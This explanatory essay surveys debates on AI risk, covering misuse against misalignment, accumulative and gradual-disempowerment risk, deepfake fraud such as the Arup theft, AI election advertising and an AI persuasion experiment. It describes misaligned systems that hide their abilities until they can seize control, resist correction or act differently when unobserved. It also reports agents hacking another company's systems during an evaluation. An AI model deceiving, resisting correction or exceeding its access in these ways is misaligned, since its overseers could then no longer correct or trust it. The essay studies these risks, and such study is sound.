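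This argument is a good answer to the scenario of a machine that gives everyone tumours in order to cure cancer. It is a weaker answer to MIRI's worry about a system that does every small job well because it is waiting for a large one. It also gives more support to the claim that people can keep control than to the claim that they will. An agent with access to all of a company's files is more convenient than one that has to ask each time, and a company in a hurry may choose it for that reason.

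Another weak point is the claim about when harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", and that this gives society many opportunities to intervene. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems during an evaluation. If systems can do damage while their developers are testing them, some safeguards have to come earlier than the essay suggests.

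The essay also made predictions that could turn out wrong, including that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the essay's points about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption, but argues that the essay still understates AI's impact.

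### What the authors revised in 2026

Readers often thought slow adoption would protect against catastrophe as well as sudden unemployment. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, understood the essay to mean that catastrophic risks would arrive only after much more innovation and adoption. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson praised the essay and accepted its economics, but asked "what if it's wrong?" He was much more worried than its authors about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

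Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that they had always had separate arguments for legitimate adoption and for misuse. A hospital may need years to change how its staff work, but a criminal attacking the hospital doesn't need to reorganise anything. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. They recommend building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by testing the computer systems of schools and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

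They describe this as a clarification, but it matters a lot for the larger question. The best-known part of their argument, the long delay between a capability and its effects, protects clerks' jobs much better than it protects people from hackers. They also concede that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, which leaves little time to prepare.

They have changed their position more clearly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems better. In 2025 Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that he did not expect it to be an exception to the usual pattern. By July 2026 he was saying that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and he gave self-improvement as an example. He still doubts that it would bring sudden change. A system that tries thousands of small adjustments to its own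 training and keeps the ones that work would count as self-improving on some definitions, but it would not replace the creativity of the world's AI researchers.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Its work will include measuring progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. The three researchers now describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defences, with resilience at the centre. All this makes their view easier to test. If agents began to produce original research that experts accepted, and progress then sped up sharply, the three would have less reason to rely on the history of electricity.

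### Misuse on a catastrophic scale

People who locate the danger in human use of AI can still think the danger is large. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *AI & Society* that human misuse of AI is a more serious catastrophic risk than machines turning against us.

A good reason to find this view plausible is that a catastrophe through misuse has fewer requirements than one through misalignment. Misuse requires a capable tool and somebody who wants to kill a great many people, and such people have existed. Misalignment requires a system with persistent goals of its own, goals that conflict badly with ours, and the ability to defeat everyone who tries to stop it. Each extra requirement makes a catastrophe less likely, other things being equal.

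But other things may not stay equal as AI improves. A would-be mass murderer has to find the tool, get past its safeguards and, in the case of a pathogen, obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. Kapoor and Narayanan want to make each of these steps harder. Those measures would be less effective against a system that could find its own way around them. Huemer's ranking could therefore be right for the next few years and wrong later, so a society that accepted it would still want to know when it stopped being right.

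### The companies behind the machines

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), argue that talk of autonomous machines, whether they save us or kill us, makes AI products sound more powerful than they are and hides the firms that build and deploy them. Timnit Gebru, who criticised the extinction statement in 2023, argues the same. In March 2023, after thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Gebru, Bender and two co-authors wrote that the harms follow from the acts of people and corporations, and that the builders of a system should be held accountable, not the system itself.

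The choice of words can matter. Suppose a health insurer's software wrongly rejects a patient's claim. A newspaper report that "the AI denied her treatment" leaves out the insurer that chose the software, the company that sold it and the manager who decided that nobody would check the results, all of whom a court or regulator could act against.

Critics have made this argument more sharply as AI executives have become more pessimistic in public. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, complains that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic describe an existential threat as though they were bystanders and someone else should prevent it. Loi and colleagues suspect that companies find it easy to worry about superintelligence because doing so does not threaten their current business, whereas rules about the harms they cause today might.

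These suspicions may be justified, but an executive's motive is weak evidence of whether his warning is true. A tobacco company that warned of the dangers of smoking to keep out smaller rivals would still have been right about smoking. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) proposes a camp for people who think both that AI executives may be trying to fool us and that AI may kill us all.

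People who appear to share this view also disagree about whom to hold responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose heavy restrictions on releasing models, partly because the burden would fall on companies "not directly responsible" for what malicious users do. Gebru, Bender and Hanna want to hold those companies responsible. The claim that "people are the danger" covers both users and companies, so it doesn't settle which of them the law should restrain.

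### A poisoner and a factory owner

The slogan that people are behind every AI harm can mean either that someone is always responsible for the harm or that the harm can't happen unless someone wants it.

A man who hates his neighbours puts arsenic in the town well. In another town, the owner of a chemical factory keeps putting off repairs to a rusty tank, and solvent leaks into the well. People fall ill in both towns, and in each case someone is to blame. Goodwill towards his neighbours would have stopped the poisoner, but it might not have prevented the leak, because the factory owner may already have been fond of his.

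The two towns also need different remedies. A lock on the well and a competent detective might stop the poisoner, but they would do nothing about the tank. The town with the tank needs an inspector with the power to close the factory, and perhaps a law that makes the owner pay for the damage.

Voice-cloning fraud resembles the poisoning because it needs somebody who means to steal. A company that built a misaligned superintelligence would resemble the factory owner. People would be responsible because they would have designed the system, paid for it and permitted it. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree, since the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also assumes that somebody builds the system. The slogan is therefore true of responsibility, even for superintelligence. But it does not show that there must be a harmful user, which someone would have to show to dismiss misalignment.

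Lack of malice does not excuse the builder either. If an inspector had warned the factory owner about the rust, and the owner had agreed but carried on, we might think him nearly as bad as the poisoner. An executive who says publicly that his product could end humanity, and keeps developing it, increases his own responsibility. Gebru and Yudkowsky, who disagree on most other questions about AI, would both hold the company responsible.

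The comparison fails in one respect, because a misaligned superintelligence, unlike solvent, might resist correction. The owner of a leaking tank can drain it after the first complaint, and a court can make him compensate the people who fell ill. If a superintelligence resisted successfully, its builder would still be responsible but could no longer put things right.

### When it might be too late to wait

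The case for concentrating on documented harms depends on being able to learn from them. Regulators usually improve after a disaster, for example by requiring more lifeboats after a ferry sinks. This fails if nobody recovers from the first large failure. Loi and colleagues set out this reply, although they oppose the priorities that people draw from it. Its proponents say that society must prevent a takeover because a superintelligence would act too quickly and cleverly for society to react. *Radical Optionality*, an online essay about AI policy, makes the milder point that governments are tempted to delay when they are uncertain and that "delay carries its own risks".

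Richards and colleagues reply that this reasoning could justify almost any precaution. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. If an infinite loss counts at any probability above zero, they ask, why not outlaw the chips or bomb the data centres? They suspect that most AI researchers would reject such measures, and so do not really believe the danger is serious.

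The comparison works against anyone who says that a tiny probability is enough. The same reasoning also counts against a worldwide ban on AI, since there is presumably some tiny chance that a ban would lead to a permanent tyranny or prevent the invention that saves us from a plague. If both choices risk an infinite loss, this reasoning can't help us choose between them.

The argument doesn't work against someone who thinks the probability is substantial. A person who refuses to cross a bridge because he sees a one in ten chance that it will collapse isn't making Pascal's wager. Some people also accept the conclusion that Richards and colleagues find absurd. Yudkowsky, for example, called in *Time* magazine in 2023 for shutting down advanced AI development altogether. The disagreement with him has to be about how likely the disaster is.

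Kapoor and Narayanan give a more practical version of this reply. They say that precautions tend to grow, and that people who want emergency powers over AI should specify where they would stop. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The American government also spent years trying to restrict encryption, which now protects online banking. They add that controls on who may have powerful AI could fail all at once if somebody found a much cheaper way to train it.

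These examples are a good reason to prefer precautions that cost little, help with several dangers and can be undone later by a government. Screening orders for synthetic DNA meets that standard fairly well, since it would hinder a terrorist whether or not he used AI. A permanent licensing system for AI research would need much stronger evidence. But the examples do not show that waiting is safe. People fear that a superintelligence could prevent Congress from changing its mind later, which nobody feared from a bomb recipe on a website.

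Richards and colleagues cite asteroids as a small extinction risk that humanity accepts and spends relatively little on. But we can be relaxed about asteroids in large part because astronomers have spent decades finding the largest ones that come near the Earth and calculating their paths. The checkpoints could serve a similar purpose for AI, provided somebody watched them and no system could get past them unnoticed.

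## The view that present harms and existential risk are connected

Some researchers think that present harms and existential risk are connected, though they mean several different things by this. Yudkowsky and Soares instead treat superintelligence as a separate subject from fraud, and so do many of the critics who call superintelligence a distraction. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with these critics mainly about which subject deserves more attention.

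Present harms might weaken a society so that it copes badly with some other danger. Many small harms might add up until the society collapses. People might gradually lose their influence as AI takes over their work, without any collapse. Or the same pressures, such as competition between developers, might produce both present harms and a dangerous superintelligence, without either causing the other. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the rest, or think that both kinds of harm matter without thinking they are connected.

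### Harms that weaken a society's defences

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term *existential risk factor* for something that may not threaten humanity's future by itself, but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. A common example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI already has effects that could increase existential risk. Their diagram traces how these effects connect AI to the main sources of existential risk. One path runs from AI through social media to pandemics. Social media companies earn money from advertising, so they train recommendation systems to keep people looking at the screen. Posts that make people angry do this well, so the systems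 show them to more people. False claims about a vaccine can spread this way, and some people who read them stop trusting health officials. When a dangerous virus arrives, these people refuse to be vaccinated or to stay at home, and the virus spreads further than it otherwise would.

The diagram has two arrows from AI to social media. One represents propagandists who use AI to spread falsehoods, and the other represents unintended effects, such as feeds that show people only what they already believe. Misinformation can therefore weaken a pandemic response whether or not anyone meant harm. No step on this path requires more advanced AI than existed in 2022.

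Researchers can check each link in this causal chain separately. The conspiracy theories about vaccines during COVID-19 make the middle links credible. The last link, to extinction, is weaker because COVID-19 killed millions of people without endangering the species. Misinformation would have to make the difference between survival and extinction in a far worse pandemic, and people might believe officials more readily if their neighbours were dying in large numbers. Some of the distrust also has nothing to do with AI, since people refused vaccines long before recommendation systems existed.

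The diagram's arrows also have no numbers attached. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen observe that tension between states affects five of their six sources of risk, while AI surveillance affects only one, the risk of a permanent repressive regime. But they call any ranking based on these counts "speculative at best". They also set aside most of the ways AI could help people respond to disasters, so we can't tell from the diagram whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall.

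The listed causes don't include fraud or job loss. The only cause linked directly to misaligned AI is rivalry between states, which could tempt developers to skip safety work. Misinformation could contribute indirectly by leaving legislatures too divided to pass laws about any danger, including AI. But this connects misinformation much more closely to pandemics and climate change than to superintelligence.

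### Small harms that add up to a collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes the stronger claim that present harms could themselves add up to an existential catastrophe. In the more familiar kind of existential risk, which she calls *decisive*, the catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In *accumulative* existential risk, many smaller disruptions weaken the systems a society depends on, until some event sets off a collapse from which the society can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where greenhouse gas emissions that seem minor individually are significant in total.

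Her main example is a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, deepfakes have become so common that people can hardly hold a rational public debate. Criminals steal identities through smart mirrors and refrigerators, and people who know that the government is watching them censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

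Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI had already made unstable. People riot, and years of fake news have left them too suspicious of one another to restore order. Errors in AI systems spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

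Misinformation, job loss and identity theft all contribute to this disaster, and none of them requires a superintelligence. But the cyberattack fits poorly with Kasirzadeh's argument that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile world, because a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster in any world. The story would illustrate her idea better if one damaged power line had set off everything else.

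Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. She replies that countries now depend on one another far more than they used to, as people learned when COVID-19 began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This interdependence is a good reason to expect crises to spread, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody would recover, because the same connections can also bring food, engineers and vaccines. The scenario is a better argument for catastrophic risk than for existential risk, and she offers "accumulative AI catastrophic risk" as a weaker version of her idea.

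A more serious objection is that the hypothesis is hard to test, because nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is an advantage, since it makes the hypothesis more realistic than a story about a single machine. She recommends monitoring for signs of instability and running computer simulations. But a realistic hypothesis can still be untestable, and no evidence could count against this one if every new harm counts as accumulation and a quiet year means only that the breaking point is further off. She does not say where the breaking points are, and she lists finding early warning signs as an open question.

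If harms from AI are wearing down societies' resilience, societies should take longer to recover from shocks of similar size. Researchers could compare how long cities take to return to normal after similar blackouts, or markets to settle after similar crashes, and see whether the times grow as AI spreads. If recovery stayed as fast while the harms multiplied, that would be evidence against accumulation, at least so far.

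### Losing influence while everything works

*Accumulative risk* is easy to confuse with gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in much the same way as Kasirzadeh defines accumulation, but illustrates it with an economy in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to live. An economy run by AI might keep working very well while failing to meet people's needs, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario the power fails and the hospitals stop working.

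Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this second idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests fairly well largely because they need people. Voting and choosing what to buy give people some control, but Kulveit and colleagues think society's dependence on human work and thought matters more, and that we tend to overlook it because it has always been there.

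Shops sell coffee because customers have money to spend, and most customers have money because they work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century. If AI did the work instead, money would stop going mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

Governments also depend on citizens to pay taxes and to serve as officials, soldiers and police, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies and used machines as police would be in a similar position.

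They make a related argument about culture. In the past, a community that adopted a very destructive ideology tended to fail, and the ideology disappeared with it, which limited harmful ideologies. AI systems could keep spreading an ideology no matter how badly it harmed its believers.

All of this can happen without anyone intending harm. Suppose the owner of a shipping company keeps her human managers because she likes them and they do good work. A competitor lets an AI system choose routes and buy fuel, and the system makes better decisions faster. She loses customers until she does the same or closes. Neither owner wants to disempower humanity, and the system does exactly what its operators ask, so the harm is structural.

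People could lose control to AI without a sudden takeover, by handing over decisions one at a time, usually for a sensible reason. Taking those decisions back becomes harder as companies that profit from AI use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Some remedies also create new problems. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy things again, but they would depend for that income on a government that needed very little from them.

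Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in its direction. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if people remain comfortable, because humanity could no longer choose its own future. That classification depends on a moral judgment about how bad a comfortable life without power would be.

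This argument connects job loss to existential risk much more closely than the others do. Losing jobs to AI would be the early part of the same process, whatever economists conclude about AI's effects on employment so far. Fraud plays almost no part in the argument. The argument also depends on AI becoming better than people at nearly all kinds of work, since workers keep some leverage as long as others need them. It requires systems far more capable than today's, though not a sudden takeover.

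The gradual disempowerment argument is easier to test than the accumulation argument. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major business decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of popular culture they produce. Their argument would look stronger if governments paid less attention to voters as labour's share of income steadily fell, and weaker if voters kept their power. One objection is that pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians still compete for their votes. A possible reply is that pensioners live in countries where the police, officials and most taxpayers are still human, and that AI would change this.

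### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both imagine a society that drifts towards disaster with little resistance. He says they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the drift. English textile workers, for example, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike over AI. Jedlička expects more conflict of this kind, perhaps between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

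He adds that people may act on what they expect AI to become long before it gets there. He uses the term *social singularity* for the point when this anticipation becomes strong enough to redirect AI development. He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union, for instance, may cope better with job losses because it has stronger protections for workers. Such differences would make a worldwide loss of influence less likely.

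This criticism is partly fair, but both accounts give some attention to resistance. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, but argue that governments could use AI to predict and shut down protests, and that countries that held back would fall behind those that didn't.

Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers often had little lasting direct effect. Strikes usually work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit's group expects AI to remove this leverage. Resistance would therefore have a better chance early on, while people still do work that others need. Jedlička also thinks that the conflict could become violent, and that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt.

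### One cause with two effects

A landlord who never pays for repairs may end up with damp walls and faulty wiring. The damp doesn't cause the faulty wiring, and drying the walls won't prevent an electrical fire, but making the landlord pay for repairs would help with both.

The account of competition in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) fits this pattern. The paper sorts catastrophic risks into malicious use, an AI race, failures inside organisations, and rogue AIs. The race is more a cause of harm than a kind of harm, because pressure from rivals leads companies to automate jobs, which could lead to mass unemployment. The same pressure encourages them to hand decisions to AI systems and to release systems they can't fully control. Such systems are easier to build than perfectly controlled ones and may still be useful enough to sell.

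Carelessness inside a company can also cause more than one kind of harm. A developer with poor security may let criminals steal its model, and one that ignores its own staff's warnings may release a system with the wrong goals. A company that cuts three months of testing to get ahead of a rival might not notice that criminals can easily use its product to clone voices, or that the system behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved.

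Competition is a common cause of present harms and existential risk, but that doesn't show that fraud leads to loss of control or that stopping fraud would make a superintelligence safer. Competition also explains only part of each harm. Criminals could still clone voices with a careful company's product. MIRI objects to today's training methods, and having no rivals would not change them. Less competition would give developers more time to find better methods, but they would still have to find them.

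Researchers could check whether competition is a common cause of misuse and disobedient systems by comparing developers. If the companies in the greatest hurry had worse records on both, that would support the argument. If the two records were unrelated, competition would probably matter less than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest.

They also describe some direct links. Severe misuse could destabilise society and make other disasters more likely, as in the risk-factor argument. Someone might also misuse an AI system by deliberately giving it ambitious goals and little supervision, and then lose control of it.

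### A takeover in a healthy society

Suppose a company builds a misaligned superintelligence in a country with honest newspapers, little crime, plenty of jobs and a trusted government. The system hides its abilities until it is sure of winning, then takes over despite these good conditions. If such a takeover is possible, existential risk from AI does not depend on present harms, and a society could reduce all those harms and still face that risk.

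Kasirzadeh can accept this, because she presents accumulation as an additional route to catastrophe. To prevent a sudden takeover, she recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, somewhat like the controls on nuclear weapons. She recommends handling accumulating harms through many separate bodies that monitor their own parts of society and share what they find. Jedlička also grants that an AI might attempt a takeover whatever was happening in public debate.

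A healthy society might be better able to prevent a takeover by a superintelligent system. Well-informed voters could demand stricter rules before anyone built the system, and a government that people trusted could act faster on an early warning. This would help most if a takeover needed time and human help, and very little if the system gave no warning and no longer needed people.

Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. A system that does what its designers intend can still replace workers, probably better than one that doesn't.

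### Taking both seriously without connecting them

Some arguments show only that both kinds of harm deserve attention. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest that people debating AI use the *risk matrix*, a business method that charts how likely each risk is and how much damage it would do. As an illustration, they place human extinction through runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact.

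They compare this to a chemical company in which one executive worries about spills and another about whether a business that uses so much carbon can survive in the long run. A sensible company would plan for both. Putting a risk on the chart does not commit anyone to drastic action, since a company can decide to tolerate the risk for now.

Sætra and Danaher also propose separating the assessment of a risk from the politics of talking about it. For example, how likely AI is to cause extinction is a separate question from who benefits when executives talk about extinction. They hope this separation would improve the conversation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, who often work apart.

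Some scholars would reject this separation because they think that choosing which risks to measure is already a political act. Emily Bender has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. Even so, the separation is useful because it stops people from treating an executive's motives as proof that he is wrong.

The chart does less to settle the argument, because MIRI would put runaway AI at the other end of the likelihood scale. The chart also plots each risk separately, so it cannot show that one makes another worse. Misinformation and pandemics would be separate entries, with no sign that misinformation could weaken the response to a pandemic. Sætra and Danaher do cite a principle that organisations should consider their risks as a whole, but following it would require a diagram of how the risks affect one another as well as a matrix.

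## How much fraud, election interference and misinformation depend on human intent

People often mention fraud, election interference and misinformation together as ways of using AI to deceive. Whether the AI obeyed and what people intended do not have the same answers for all three. Fraud is the easiest case because it is always intentional. Misinformation is harder because people can come to believe a falsehood that nobody wanted them to believe.

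### The theft from Arup

In January 2024 a Hong Kong employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer at head office. It invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The conference was a *deepfake*, synthetic video or audio that imitates a real person. *LCQ9*, a written reply from the Hong Kong government to a legislator in June 2024, describes the theft without naming the firm. The police believed that the fraudster had made the conference in advance from video clips and voice recordings that anyone could download.

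The video was prerecorded, so nobody on screen could have answered a question. The fraudster gave the instruction to pay, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. The firm had lost about HK$200 million (US$26 million) in 15 transfers by the time someone told the police (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

People made all the decisions in the Arup fraud, and it would not have happened if nobody had meant to steal. Somebody chose the firm, picked the executive to imitate, collected the clips, wrote the email and decided when to end the call. The employee then authorised the payments. The software produced the faces and voices the fraudster wanted, so a more obedient system would not have reduced Arup's losses.

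Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, describes the theft similarly in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). He calls it "technology-enhanced social engineering" and hesitates to call it a cyberattack because the thieves did not break into any of the firm's systems. He thinks this kind of crime is as old as recorded history. He later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with free software. It took about 45 minutes, and he didn't find the result very convincing.

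The Hong Kong police advise people to ask a video caller to turn their head, and to phone the person supposedly requesting money before paying. Asking for a head turn would have exposed the recording used to defraud Arup, but it may fail against a live deepfake that can move when asked. The phone call works however good the forgery is, provided the employee dials a number that the fraudster did not supply. A company rule requiring that call before payment may therefore remain useful for longer than any method of spotting fakes.

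Arup's loss was also very unusual. The police began to keep separate figures for deepfake fraud in 2023, and by the end of May 2024 they had recorded three cases. In one, a gang used face-swapping software to apply for loans and took HK$200,000. In another, a fake boss on a video call obtained nearly HK$4 million. Arup was the third, and it lost about 98% of the total. The Hong Kong government later reported 20,760 deception cases of every kind in the first half of 2025.

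### What the loss figures count

The latest national figures for the United States come from the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports from victims of online crime. In 2025 the center received just over a million complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. About 2% of the complaints (22,364) contained information related to AI, and these accounted for about 4% of the losses ($893 million).

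The shares below are calculated from the FBI's figures. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier to get a company to pay.

| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
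| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonation of government officials | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All crimes | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The Arup theft resembles business email compromise, which cost American victims about $3 billion in 2025. Complaints that mention AI account for only 1% of those losses, so criminals evidently steal a great deal this way without any AI that their victims notice. Losses to "distress" scams, in which criminals imitate a relative in trouble, came to just over $5 million, although voice-cloning calls of this kind are probably the best-known example of AI fraud.

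These figures count fraud that involved AI, as far as victims could tell, whether or not it would have succeeded without AI. Suppose two pensioners each lose $10,000. One pays because she hears a perfect copy of her grandson's voice, but would have hung up on a stranger. The other falls for the returns promised by a fake investment scheme, and would have fallen for them just as readily if the criminal had written the messages himself instead of using a chatbot.

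The FBI's total could overstate or understate what AI adds. Many victims never learn that a machine wrote to them, and the FBI says that many people who lose money to investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. But the total also includes losses that would have happened without AI. The label "AI-related information" may also cover complaints in which AI was only part of the sales pitch, such as when a seller calls a worthless trading program intelligent.

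Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if all of the $893 million was lost because of AI, and nobody had lost money this way in 2024, AI would explain only about a fifth of the increase. The share could be higher only if victims often didn't notice that AI was used. The FBI did not record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024, so its data can't show a trend yet.

If AI made fraud much more effective, victims might also lose more money each time. The average loss in investment complaints that mention AI is about $145,000, compared with $118,500 in all investment complaints. In romance fraud, the average loss is lower when the victim mentions AI, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000 overall. Criminals may use AI on different kinds of victims, so these averages are weak evidence, but they do not suggest a large, general effect.

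### Synthetic media in the 2026 midterms

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped a foreign government's secret operation to influence elections. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. They tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. A researcher at Clemson University said the copy seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. The operation depended on human intent, because ChatGPT was carrying out what the operatives wanted.

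Synthetic media in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 came largely from the campaigns and their supporters. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, run by academics who track political advertising, had found at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Its count reached 220 by 11 October. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that final spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 election cycle.

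The sponsors of these advertisements all wanted to hurt an opponent, as is normal in an election, but not all of them tried to deceive. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, hiding in a Trojan horse with three other politicians in bronze armour, which nobody would mistake for news footage. Another included a fabricated family photograph and showed him laughing at cards that read "Death to America". This second advertisement carried an AI label, and the committee that paid for it said it was "grounded" in his public statements.

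A third case is harder to judge. The Republican senators' campaign committee showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, reading his old posts aloud and adding comments he never made. A viewer who knew the posts were real might well have believed the comments were too. According to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026), only 27% of the 220 advertisements had an AI label.

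### Seeing an advertisement, believing it and voting differently

The $187 million is what sponsors paid to show the advertisements. It roughly indicates that many people saw them, which is *exposure*, but it doesn't show that AI influenced the result. *Persuasion* would mean that some of those people changed their minds, and a *changed vote* would mean that they then voted for a different candidate, or voted when they would otherwise have stayed at home.

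People can see a political advertisement without being persuaded by it. In KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), Ryan Leverenz, a voter and programmer in Dallas, remembered thinking that some of the advertisements he saw were obviously fake, but he could not recall anything about their content. Strategists and analysts in the article said that AI advertisements had not made a memorable difference. They may be right, but their view is a professional judgement rather than a measurement.

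The election results don't show whether the method worked either. More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans, and many of them lost, but a candidate who lost by five points might have lost by six without the advertisements. Ken Paxton's supporters in Texas used AI to show his rival for the Republican nomination dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won. His campaign and its supporters also made several deepfakes of Talarico, his opponent in the general election, and Paxton lost.

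A campaign could run a better test by showing an AI advertisement in a randomly chosen half of its districts and comparing the votes there with those in the other half. It would also have to compare AI advertisements with ordinary ones to find out whether AI did more than lower the price of advertising.

In a survey by a centre at the University of California San Diego, about 61% of Americans were concerned that deceptive deepfakes had affected the election. The survey doesn't show whether this concern was justified, but the concern itself can do harm, since people who expect fakes may dismiss a genuine recording. *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (UA.News, 2026) mentions a New York University study suggesting that such advertisements probably work better for raising money and getting supporters to vote than for changing anyone's choice of candidate. Those effects could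 also alter an election, although this account of the study is second-hand.

Falsehoods about elections can also hurt people without changing any votes, for example if threats of violence lead an election official to resign. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that officials increasingly face such threats because of misinformation, some of it supported by AI.

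### An experiment on persuasion

The best evidence that AI can persuade comes from experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four of them, conducted in Britain with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The participants did not know whether their partner was human.

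The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The most persuasive could win £1,000. Compared with the control group, the debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary members of the public by 4.7. AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

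Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The coaching did not significantly improve their results. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

That result suggests the AI won mostly by saying more. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false.

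In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. So AI can affect what people do as well as what they say they think, at least when the stakes are small.

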